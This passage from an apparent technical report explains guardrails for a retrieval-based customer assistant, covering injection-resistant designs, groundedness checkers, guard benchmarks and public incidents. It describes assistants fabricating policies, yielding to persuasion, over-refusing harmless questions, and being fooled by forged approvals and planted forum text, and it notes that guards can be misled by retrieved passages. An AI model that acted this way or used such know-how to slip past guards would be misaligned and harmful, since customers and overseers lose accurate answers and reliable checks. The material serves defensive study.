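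Routers also reject good questions that contain a trigger word. A rule against discussing staff matters might block a customer who asks whether the staff have tried a particular kettle. When *Carolina Guide*'s assistant rejects a question as off-topic, it searches for related material it is allowed to discuss and suggests another way to ask. This adds about 150 milliseconds.

After the search, another check can compare the question with the passages found. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then measures how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

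cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The assistant rejects a question if its average similarity to the passages is below 0.3. This can prevent some fabrication by stopping questions unrelated to the documents. But relevant passages may still lack the answer. The kettle question would probably pass because the manual has plenty about refunds, even though it doesn't include how long they take.

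### How many innocent people a filter blocks

Suppose 10,000 questions reach the manipulation classifier and 200 of them are attacks. The classifier catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other questions.

| | Attacks | Ordinary questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 190 | 98 | 288 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 people it blocks (assuming one question each), 98 did nothing wrong. That is 34%, or about a third, even though the classifier makes a mistake on only 1% of ordinary questions. There are so many ordinary questions that 1% of them is still a large number. In general:

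innocent share of those blocked = (1 − a) × f / [(1 − a) × f + a × d]

Here a is the share of questions that are attacks, f is the false positive rate and d is the share of attacks that the classifier catches. If only 20 of the 10,000 questions were attacks, the same classifier would catch 19 of them and block about 100 innocent people, who would make up 84% of those blocked. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary questions, that share would be about 1%. So a shop that sees few attacks can't use a test like that to judge how a filter will treat its customers.

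Extra filters add their own false positives. Five filters that each blocked a different 1% of ordinary questions would together block 5% of them. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filters, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

The shop should therefore respond mildly when the classifier flags a message. It could ask the customer to rephrase, or let the conversation continue without access to refunds or customer records. Banning the customer would make each false positive much more harmful.

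### Ranking the text that the model reads

The question now enters the context with the system prompt and the passages. In the system prompt, the shop can, for example, tell the model to answer only from the manual, admit when the manual has no answer and never promise a refund after 30 days. These rules take almost no effort to add and cover all three failures. In the persuasion experiments, one such sentence helped GPT-4o mini a great deal and Qwen 2.5-7B hardly at all. A system prompt is still only text, so its effect depends on how much weight the model gives it.

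Developers can train models to give some instructions more weight than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. They proposed ranking instructions by source and training models to follow lower-ranked instructions only when they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's chatbot should comply with a request to speak Spanish, because that is compatible with its job, but it should ignore or refuse a customer's order to sell a car for $1.

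Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which lower-ranked instructions were either compatible with higher-ranked ones or in conflict with them. For the compatible examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to fulfil the whole request. For the conflicting examples, it learned to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The trained model resisted attacks better, including kinds missing from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

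Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn OpenAI's current ranking into a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and takes the sources in order of rank, ending with tools such as search. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that would satisfy source i, then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If a customer asks for an answer in French, the procedure keeps only the French replies that obey the shop's rules. If a customer demands a refund after 47 days, no reply can both grant the refund and obey those rules, so the demand has no effect.

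Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a program could mark, such as keeping a PIN secret. During training, another model kept searching for messages that would make GPT-5-Mini fail. A model could pass by refusing whenever it saw the word "password", so the researchers included harmless requests that only looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. Average resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Chat quality fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40 on a measure of user preference.

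This training addresses yielding and disclosure, but it helps little with fabrication, since the toaster question involved no conflict between instructions. The ranks are also coarse. Manual pages and customer reviews both arrive as search results, so by default they share the lowest rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five levels in training, and that it is unclear whether they could handle more.

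Changing the network itself can also help. *ASIDE* marks documents as data by splitting each token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). This adds no parameters. In one test, the share of planted instructions that worked fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but in another it fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. The software must also know in advance which text is data, which is harder to determine for a customer's message than for the manual.

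### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

If some text still fools the model, the damage depends on what the model can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six assistant designs that follow this rule, and the table applies them to the shop.

| Design | How the shop could use it | What could still go wrong |
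|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as opening a return, and never reads the results. | The list may lack what an honest customer needs. |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text. | Planted text could alter the wording of an email that the plan includes. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each review and returns only a yes or no, which ordinary software counts. | A dishonest review still gets a vote. |
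| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads outside text. Another reads that text but has no tools. | The model without tools could return altered text, which the software then passes on. |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, which the software then runs on the outside text. | The text could still change the content of a message. |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply. | The message could still influence the query. |

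Context minimisation would help with the customer who wanted a refund after 47 days. The model writing the reply would see the purchase date and the refund rule but not the appeal to ten years of loyalty. It would also miss any useful details in the customer's message, such as a report that the kettle was leaking, unless the query had included them.

David C recommends a simpler rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While dealing with a customer, the assistant could do only what the customer can already do on the website. It could open a return but not issue a £15 credit, however persuasive the customer was.

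None of these designs would stop the assistant from making up an answer, so the shop also has to check what it writes.

### Checking the answer claim by claim

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to the kettle question, telling the customer that they can return the kettle because they bought it less than 30 days ago, that the shop will pay the postage, and that the refund will arrive within five working days. A groundedness check splits the draft into claims and tests each one against the retrieved passages.

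| Claim | What the manual says | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can get a refund after 12 days. | Refunds are available within 30 days. | Supported |
| The shop pays the return postage. | Customers pay unless the item is faulty. | Contradicted |
| The money arrives within five working days. | Nothing | Baseless |

Two of the three claims fail, so the shop shouldn't send the draft. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses almost the same three labels. It checks each claim against short passages first and then against all the documents, because a small contradiction can be hard to spot in a long document, while a short passage may leave out something important.

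*MiniCheck* (2024) gives a simpler definition, with two possible results. Let M(D, c) be 1 if passage D supports claim c, and 0 otherwise. A claim passes if at least one passage supports it, and an answer passes only if all its claims do:

answer passes if, for every claim c, the largest M(D, c) over all passages D is 1

The check can confirm a claim only if a single passage supports all of it. Suppose one page of the manual says that the shop pays the postage on faulty items, and another says that scratches count as faults. Neither page alone shows that the shop pays to return a scratched kettle, so the check would reject that correct answer unless the software joined the pages.

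Splitting an answer into separate claims helps because one sentence can mix true and false ones. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary sentence said that airlines blamed weather and labour problems on forces beyond their control, and that experts disagreed. The source article supported three of the sentence's four claims. It didn't support the claim that experts disagreed about the weather, because its expert had accepted that airlines can't control it.

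Checking each fact in an answer separately is a lot of work. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110–150 words that contained 26–41 separate facts, so comparing each fact with five documents took 130–205 checks. Checking more claims also makes a wrong rejection more likely. If a checker wrongly rejected 1% of sound claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject about 26% of sound answers with 30 claims each. *MiniCheck* reduces the work by training a small model to judge a whole sentence without splitting it first. The researchers left one piece of necessary evidence out of some training documents, so the model learned to detect when part of a sentence lacked support.

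Another check takes much less computation. It compares the overall meaning of the answer with that of the passages. The railway assistant rejects an answer if its average similarity to the passages is below 0.5. This could catch an answer on the wrong subject, but it would probably miss the error about postage, because "the shop pays the return postage" and "the customer pays the return postage" differ by only one word.

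A checker can miss errors when it can't read the relevant text. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with errors planted in answers about long documents. A checker limited to 8,000 tokens found 6% of the errors, while one that could read the full documents found 55%.

The supported claim about the kettle still relies on the customer's word. The manual confirms the 30-day rule, but the order system has to confirm that the customer bought the kettle 12 days ago. The check also doesn't establish that the manual is right. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defends testing only whether the passages support a claim, arguing that a retrieval-based assistant is meant to answer only from them.

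### Filtering what the answer gives away

A groundedness check would approve a reply that repeated the staff page, so the assistant needs a separate filter for disclosure. Fixed patterns can find email addresses and card numbers, but forbidden advice is harder to define. The British government's GOV.UK Chat uses further calls to a language model to check for private data, political rhetoric and advice on illegal acts, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*.

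The shop could block any reply containing "£15". That would catch a direct quotation from the staff page but miss "fifteen pounds", and it would also stop the assistant from telling a customer that a whisk costs £15.

Chat assistants often display a reply as the model writes it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole reply. NVIDIA warns that users may see objectionable text before an output check detects it. The system in *DCD* (2026) examines the first 150 tokens while the model is still writing, which avoids extra delay but would miss an error near the end of a long answer. The shop could hold back every reply until the checks finish, but customers would wait longer.

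### What to send when a check fails

The assistant would do better to give a partial answer than to abstain, because abstaining would also withhold the correct part of its answer about the kettle. It would tell the customer that they can have a refund if the order system confirms the date, that they must pay the postage because the colour isn't a fault, and that the manual doesn't include how long the refund will take.

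Some software corrects drafts automatically. In Microsoft's example, its groundedness service changes "SuperWidget v2.1" to "v2.2" to match the source. A similar correction could fix the claim about postage, since the manual has the right answer. But the software would have to delete the claim about five working days, because the manual has nothing to replace it with.

Links to the manual would let the customer check the answer. *Carolina Guide*'s assistant must include a minimum number of citations in any substantive reply. But counting links doesn't show that the linked pages support the answer. A reply could link to the refund rule and still invent the five working days.

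For the question about timing, the assistant could transfer the customer to an employee, who may know the answer and could add it to the manual. People can also approve unusual refunds or other sensitive actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so sending them every doubtful case could make their checks less reliable.

### Ways to build a check, and what they cost

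Developers can build most of these checks in several ways.

| Method | Suited to | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Card numbers, dates, access rights | Miss anything the rule's author didn't foresee |
| Small trained classifier | A narrow judgement made many times, such as groundedness | Makes more mistakes on text unlike its training examples |
| Second language model | Rules that are easiest to state in words, such as "no medical advice" | Adds delay and can itself misread or obey the text |
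| Programmable layer | Deciding which check or action comes next | Follows the wrong path if it misreads the user's intent |

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, is a programmable layer between the user and the model. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the original version worked. A language model first reduced the user's message to a short description of its intent, such as "ask about refund". The toolkit then looked for a matching path that the developer had written in a simple language called Colang, and followed it if there was one. Otherwise, the model chose the next step. Finally, the model wrote the reply. Developers could add checks at any point on a path, including a fact-check that asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the retrieved passages supported the reply.

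These steps ran one after another, so a reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call to the model. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

Newer measurements show smaller delays. In NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, a chatbot that answered from company documents took an average of 0.91 seconds without guardrails. Content checks on the question and the answer raised this to 1.29 seconds, jailbreak detection to 1.36 and topic control to 1.44. Small checkers can be much faster. Working on one sample at a time, Liu's full-document checker took about 16 milliseconds for a short sample and about 67 milliseconds for a sample of 24,000 tokens.

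Running checks in parallel also saves time. If three checks took 50, 80 and 300 milliseconds, they would add 430 milliseconds in sequence but only 300 in parallel. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, checks each question against all of a customer's chosen policies in parallel. If the question fails, AWS discards the model's work and returns a fixed message.

The fees are low. AWS's price list for Europe, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, gives fees of about €0.26 per 1,000 units of text for filtering harmful content, the same for blocking forbidden topics, and €0.17 for finding sensitive information. Filters based on fixed patterns or word lists are free. Running all three paid filters on 10,000 exchanges would cost about €14 if every question and every answer counted as one unit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced price cuts of 80% for content filters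 and 85% for forbidden topics.

Mistakes are likely to cost the shop more than the checks do. If an employee spent five minutes helping each of the 98 customers the classifier wrongly blocked, that would take more than eight hours.

### When the guard is also a language model

A language model used as a guard receives its instructions and the text it checks through a single channel, just like the model it protects. An attacker may therefore persuade it that a message is harmless, or include an instruction to approve the message. Willison titled one article in his series *Prompt injection* "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that a guard makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool two models, but offers no guarantee.

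How much protection a guard adds depends on whether the same attacks fool both the guard and the assistant. Suppose that 10% of attacks fool the assistant and 5% get past the guard. If the two failures were unrelated, only 0.5% of attacks would succeed. If every attack that got past the guard also fooled the assistant, 5% would succeed, ten times as many. Two copies of the same model would probably share many weaknesses, and models from different companies may share some because they learn from similar text. A guard may also be too lenient when checking text written by the same model it runs on. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) raises this concern about toolkits that use language models to check other models, citing evidence that models favour their own outputs.

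The shop can reduce the overlap by limiting what the guard reads. A groundedness checker needs the draft and the passages, but not the customer's plea. An attacker would then have to get the assistant to write something that also fooled the checker, which should be harder than addressing the checker directly.

Ordinary code can also enforce a limit without using a model. For example, the program that pays refunds can read the purchase date from the order system, count the days and block the payment after 30. Because it never processes the customer's message, flattery, false authority and planted instructions have no effect on it. It can still fail if the date is wrong, the programmer made a mistake or somebody gave the assistant a way around it.

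A refund program that checks the purchase date can block a refund for a 47-day-old kettle, but it can't check everything the assistant writes, and the assistant may already have promised the customer a refund. A filter could look for promises, but recognising them in free text would probably require another model. The shop could instead have the refund program write the confirmation and send it only after checking the date. The assistant could still promise a refund in its own words, so the shop would also need to tell customers that only the program's message confirms one.

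## Tests of guardrails

Even with all these guardrails, the shop would not know how many bad messages and answers get through, or how many honest customers the guardrails obstruct. Published tests can help it find out, but two guards with the same score can behave very differently, and some test sets make guards look better than they are.

### What a fair test measures

A guard that blocked everything would catch every bad answer, so a test has to report the false positive rate along with the catch rate. Many benchmarks average the two results:

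balanced accuracy = (share of bad items caught + share of good items allowed) / 2

Balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on sound answers and on bad ones, can hide opposite faults. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. On 2,675 of these answers, Perplexity's Decider, which picks a verdict instead of writing text, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Decider wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound answers and missed 31.5% of the bad ones, while GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%.

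If 100 of every 1,000 draft replies at the shop contained an unsupported claim, Decider would let through about 32 of them and hold back 29 sound drafts. GPT-6 Sol would let through 6 and hold back 259 sound drafts. The better choice depends on what happens to the drafts held back. If an employee has to read each one, 259 sound drafts would add a lot of work. Price matters too, since checking the whole set cost $0.09 with Decider and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol.

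These rates may not hold for the shop's own customers. To measure its own rates, the shop could run a guard in the background for a month, recording its verdicts without blocking anything. Employees would then read a random sample of the messages it flagged and of those it passed, because they wouldn't see what it missed if they read only the flagged ones. The sample has to be fairly large. If a guard flags none of n ordinary questions, the shop can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below 1% would take about 300 questions without a mistake, and a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

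A test should also use natural errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained the same kind of detector on several collections. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* (the share of flagged answers that are bad) with *recall* (the share of bad answers that it flags). The detector scored 0.671 and 0.663 on two collections of errors that models had made by themselves. It scored 0.996 on HaluEval, whose creators had told a language model to write wrong answers, apparently because errors written on request have a recognisable style.

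A score on a fixed list of known attacks also overstates protection because it is an average, while an attacker needs only one attack that works. A guard that always stops 990 of the 1,000 attacks on a list and never stops the other ten scores 99%, but anyone who finds one of those ten can use it repeatedly. The developers may also have trained the guard on the same list, and the list can't include attacks that people invent after seeing the guard. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers typically develop new ways past defences that used to work. A fair test therefore needs testers who can adapt to the guard, and should report how much effort they spent.

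### What retrieved documents do to a guard

Most safety tests present a question by itself, but a guard on a retrieval-based assistant may also read the passages that the search returned. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these passages change the guard's verdict. Five guards judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. Three of the guards were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were open models from OpenAI instructed to act as guards. The passages did not make the questions less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

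On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, ranging from about 3% to 24%. Of these changes, 72% were for the worse, meaning that a guard had recognised the question as harmful and then passed it. The researchers also had the guards judge 54,179 replies from eight models, with and without the passages. Of these verdicts, 8.4% changed, and in a sample of 150 checked by hand, 64% of the changes were for the worse.

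These changes do not seem to have been just random. When the guards checked 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of their verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. The passages seem to have made the guards more likely to answer "safe" whatever the question, perhaps because guards associate encyclopaedic text with harmless requests. A single passage produced most of the effect. Telling the guards to ignore the passages made verdicts change less often in several cases, but for four of the five guards that checked questions, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse.

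The shop can avoid part of this problem by having the guard that looks for manipulation read only the customer's message, but a groundedness check needs the passages. A guard's stability in one job also doesn't reliably predict its stability in another, since the smaller OpenAI model was the second most stable of the five at checking questions and the least stable at checking replies.

### Safe models, safe documents and unsafe answers

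Retrieved passages can also weaken the assistant's own refusals. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the passages. Unsafe passages explain only some of this increase, because the two models used as judges agreed on a harmful passage in only 5.3% of the sets of passages. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers.

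| Model | No passages | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma's low figures are misleading. It was poor at finding answers in documents and refused to answer 22.2% of a set of harmless questions, so it may have seemed safe because it couldn't do the task.

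An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave after being shown safe passages. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by using a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, it added information from its training, although its instructions limited it to the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training has less effect on requests to summarise sources because they look so unlike the training examples. Similarly, Joren and colleagues found that adding passages to harmless questions made models less likely to abstain.

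Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found a less consistent effect in a later study, *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They chose the documents instead of relying on a search, and asked five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not, and with random documents. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the document contained the answer. With documents that were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, one was slightly less safe, and Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly less safe.

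The two studies may differ because a passage that An's judges called safe could still have contained useful facts. Random documents produced the fewest unsafe answers, which suggests that a longer context alone doesn't weaken a model's refusals. But this may only be because the models looked for an answer in the documents and found none. A shop that wants to know whether its assistant is safe should test it with the manual attached, because a model that is safe without documents may not be safe with them.

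### How accurate groundedness checkers are

The main public comparison of groundedness checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which tests how well they judge "whether statements are supported by evidence documents" (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). It has 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 collections. In mid-November 2026, the best published average balanced accuracy was 79.45%, and the top five systems were within about a percentage point of each other.

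In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for their own checker, a statistical tie. They sell the checker, but they fixed its design before the test, ran the test once and published every verdict. GauntletScore combines the judgements of three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On average, it accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones.

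The RAGTruth claims are the closest to the shop's case. Only about 8% of them are unsupported, so there are many false positives, as there were with the manipulation classifier. The table compares GauntletScore with one of its three component models used alone. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| | GauntletScore | One component model |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | 87.9% |
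| Unsupported claims caught, of 1,269 | 1,152 | 1,057 |
| Supported claims rejected, of 15,102 | 2,280 | 1,133 |
| Share of rejected claims that were supported | 66% | 52% |

The combined checker caught 95 more unsupported claims, but it also rejected about 1,150 more supported ones, or 12 for every extra error caught. These changes cancel out in balanced accuracy because supported claims are so much more common.

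Some of these rejections may have been correct. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, the people who labelled RAGTruth missed many unsupported passages, which could make GPT-6 Sol look more prone to false alarms than it is.

GauntletScore accepted 84.9% of the supported claims here. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept all five claims in only 44% of replies with five supported claims. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same replies.

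### Where checkers fail

Paraphrase can lead checkers to reject supported claims or miss fabrications. In a set of news summaries that heavily reword their sources, GauntletScore accepted only 65% of the supported claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found a similar bias in five earlier checkers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) note that simpler checks that compare surface wording can miss paraphrased fabrications. They instead have a second model read the documents, the question and the answer, and train a small classifier on that model's activations. In all four models they tried, the classifier's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher than when they asked the model for a verdict. As in Nguyen's experiments on abstention, the activations contained information that the model didn't use well in its own decision.

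Answers that combine distant parts of a source are also difficult to check, and Godbole and Jia's checkers were biased against them. The answer for the customer with the scratched kettle is one example, since it depends on two pages of the manual. All six detectors that Chen and colleagues compared did worse on long texts, with F1 scores 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the supplied text was longer than 5,000 characters than when it was under 1,000.

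One wrong detail in a long answer can be hard to spot among many correct ones. On summaries of full news articles, the six published systems with the highest averages on LLM-AggreFact had balanced accuracies of only 64–68%. GauntletScore reached 76%, partly by checking each sentence separately. It still caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and because there were so few unsupported summaries to test on, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 83%.

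A checker may also fail on text unlike its training examples. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested detectors that mark the unsupported words in an answer. One trained on RAGTruth scored an F1 of 0.865 on question answering from that collection but 0.367 on open questions from elsewhere. GPT-5-mini, given instructions but no special training, scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on every kind of task. A general model with steadier results may suit the shop better than a specially trained detector, unless the detector's training text resembles the shop's manual.

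*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested checkers on answers from coding agents. MiniCheck-7B caught every bad answer, but half of the answers it flagged were sound. Its F1 was 0.67, the same score a program would get by flagging every answer if half of them were bad.

### A strong result for filters

Filters can work very well on a narrow subject. Anthropic built a system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system used 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. In a public contest to break the system, testers found one *universal jailbreak*, an approach that works on many different forbidden questions.

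In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic reported tests of the successor to an older guardrail system. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no way to get detailed answers to all eight target questions. In a month of background testing on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. The extra computing it needed was about 3.5% of what the company's rebuilt version of the older system needed.

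The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% exaggerates the difference between the designs, because the rebuilt older system refused only 0.073%. The evidence on protection is also less certain than it looks. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one if each attempt were independent. The results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts working outside the contest did, with substantial effort.

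The shop shouldn't expect a rate like 0.05% from its own filter. Questions about nerve agents are rare and look different from most conversations, but a customer trying to talk the assistant into a refund may write almost the same message as a customer who is owed one.

### Limiting what a model can do

Tests of agents have to measure whether the agent is still useful with a defence in place. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 70 tools for doing them. It also has 27 malicious goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text in what the agent reads.

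A filter can make an agent much less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with no defence and 32% with a filter that looked for planted instructions. It completed 70% when the defence was simply to repeat the user's request. These figures don't measure how many attacks the agent resisted. They also understate what is possible, because in some tasks the planted text had replaced information the agent needed, such as the details of a bill it had to pay, and no defence could recover it.

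CaMeL limits the agent's actions instead. In its "code, then execute" design, the model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested CaMeL and a version for teams of agents, and found that neither completed a reasonable number of tasks without a full description of what every tool returns.

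A developer writes these descriptions once, with little work. The shop could easily do it for an order system that always returns a date, a price and a product name. The design suits other requests less well. If an employee told the assistant to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, the assistant couldn't plan the steps without reading the email.

Whether the shop needs such limits depends on what a successful attack would cost:

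expected loss = number of attacks × share that succeed × loss from each success

If the shop gets 200 attacks a month and its filters stop 95% of them, ten succeed. If the assistant can only answer questions from a public manual, each success might produce an embarrassing reply that costs £5 of an employee's time to correct, or £50 in total. Layered filters are good enough for that assistant, and a restricted design would add work and remove features for little benefit. But if the assistant could pay refunds of up to £200, the same ten successes could cost £2,000, and more once other people heard about them.

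Filters reduce the share of attacks that succeed. That share is the hardest number in the formula to know, because attackers can raise it by adapting. Limits reduce the loss from each successful attack, and the shop can work out that loss from the system's design. This is the best argument for putting refunds and customer records behind ordinary code, even if the filters score well. Such limits matter most for harm that the shop can't reverse, such as the release of customers' addresses.

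To catch invented answers, such as the policy on toasters, the shop would still depend on a groundedness checker and have to put up with its false alarms. But the customer who asked about the toaster wasn't trying to get past a guardrail, so the checker's catch rate measured on the shop's own traffic one month should be a fair guide to the next, as long as the manual, the model and the customers' questions stay much the same.

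## Failures and audits of public assistants

The shop can measure its own assistant's mistakes, but outsiders have to rely on incident reports and audits. An incident report, such as a news story or a court case, shows that an assistant failed at least once. An auditor asks an assistant a chosen set of questions and counts the bad answers to estimate how often it fails on questions of that kind.

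### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling if they sent in a form within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept such claims after the trip.

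Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, applied for a partial refund within a week, and was still asking for it in February. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides couldn't agree, and the dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, a customer, had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave untrue or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission",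 because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its contract as well, but never produced them. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether a well-written disclaimer could protect a company. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including $650.88 in damages. (It made two slips of $10 in its sums, both at Moffatt's expense, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

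A court that reasoned this way might hold the kitchenware shop responsible for the gift policy its assistant invented, if the cousin in Norway paid to return the toaster because of that policy. The case for the promised kettle refund would be weaker, because the customer had already bought the kettle 47 days earlier and lost nothing by believing the assistant.

Nobody established that the chatbot in the Air Canada case used a language model, though people often cite the case as an AI hallucination. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether it used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation with it took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the wrong rule into a script. The case is useful evidence of what a company may owe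 for a false answer, but not of how often language models give one.

### Assistants with access to accounts

An assistant that can change an account or pay out money can do more damage than one that only answers questions. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes security research on assistants of this kind. The research earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs such programmes.

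Some of the assistants did not properly check who was writing to them, and so gave out information from another customer's account or acted on it. Others mistook text from outsiders for the company's own. One accepted a forged approval, which led to a $4,200 refund. Another offered a nonexistent promotional code because somebody had mentioned it in a comment on the company's forum. Employees who looked at that answer would have seen an ordinary citation, and a groundedness check would probably have passed it.

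Several of the flaws were in the software around the model, such as the code that matches a message to an account, and would have caused failures even if no customer could persuade the model. Human approval did not always help, because an employee and an assistant could see different contents in the same message. If the shop has an employee approve unusual refunds, the employee should see exactly the text that the model read.

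Companies evidently took many of these reports seriously enough to pay for them, though the programme for Google's Chrome browser marked one as "Won't Fix". Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't count the assistants that resisted, so we can't calculate a failure rate from their examples.

Madgula (2026), in *Are Chatbots A Backdoor To The Next Big Hack?*, reports that attackers hijacked several high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant in the first week of June 2026.

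Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* presents a month-long security test of two assistants in live use on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One helped with IT and security and the other with software development. Both acted with the broad permissions of their own accounts instead of those of the person asking. Security specialists call such a program a *confused deputy* because it lends its authority to someone who lacks it. An employee who isn't allowed to open a file might learn its contents by asking the assistant for a summary.

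This attack shows that the risk exists in working systems as well as in laboratory tests. Because it was deliberate, it doesn't show how often employees stumble on secrets. David C's rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, would address the risk directly.

### Which failures come to light

Before a failure can appear on a list of incidents, somebody has to notice it and make it public:

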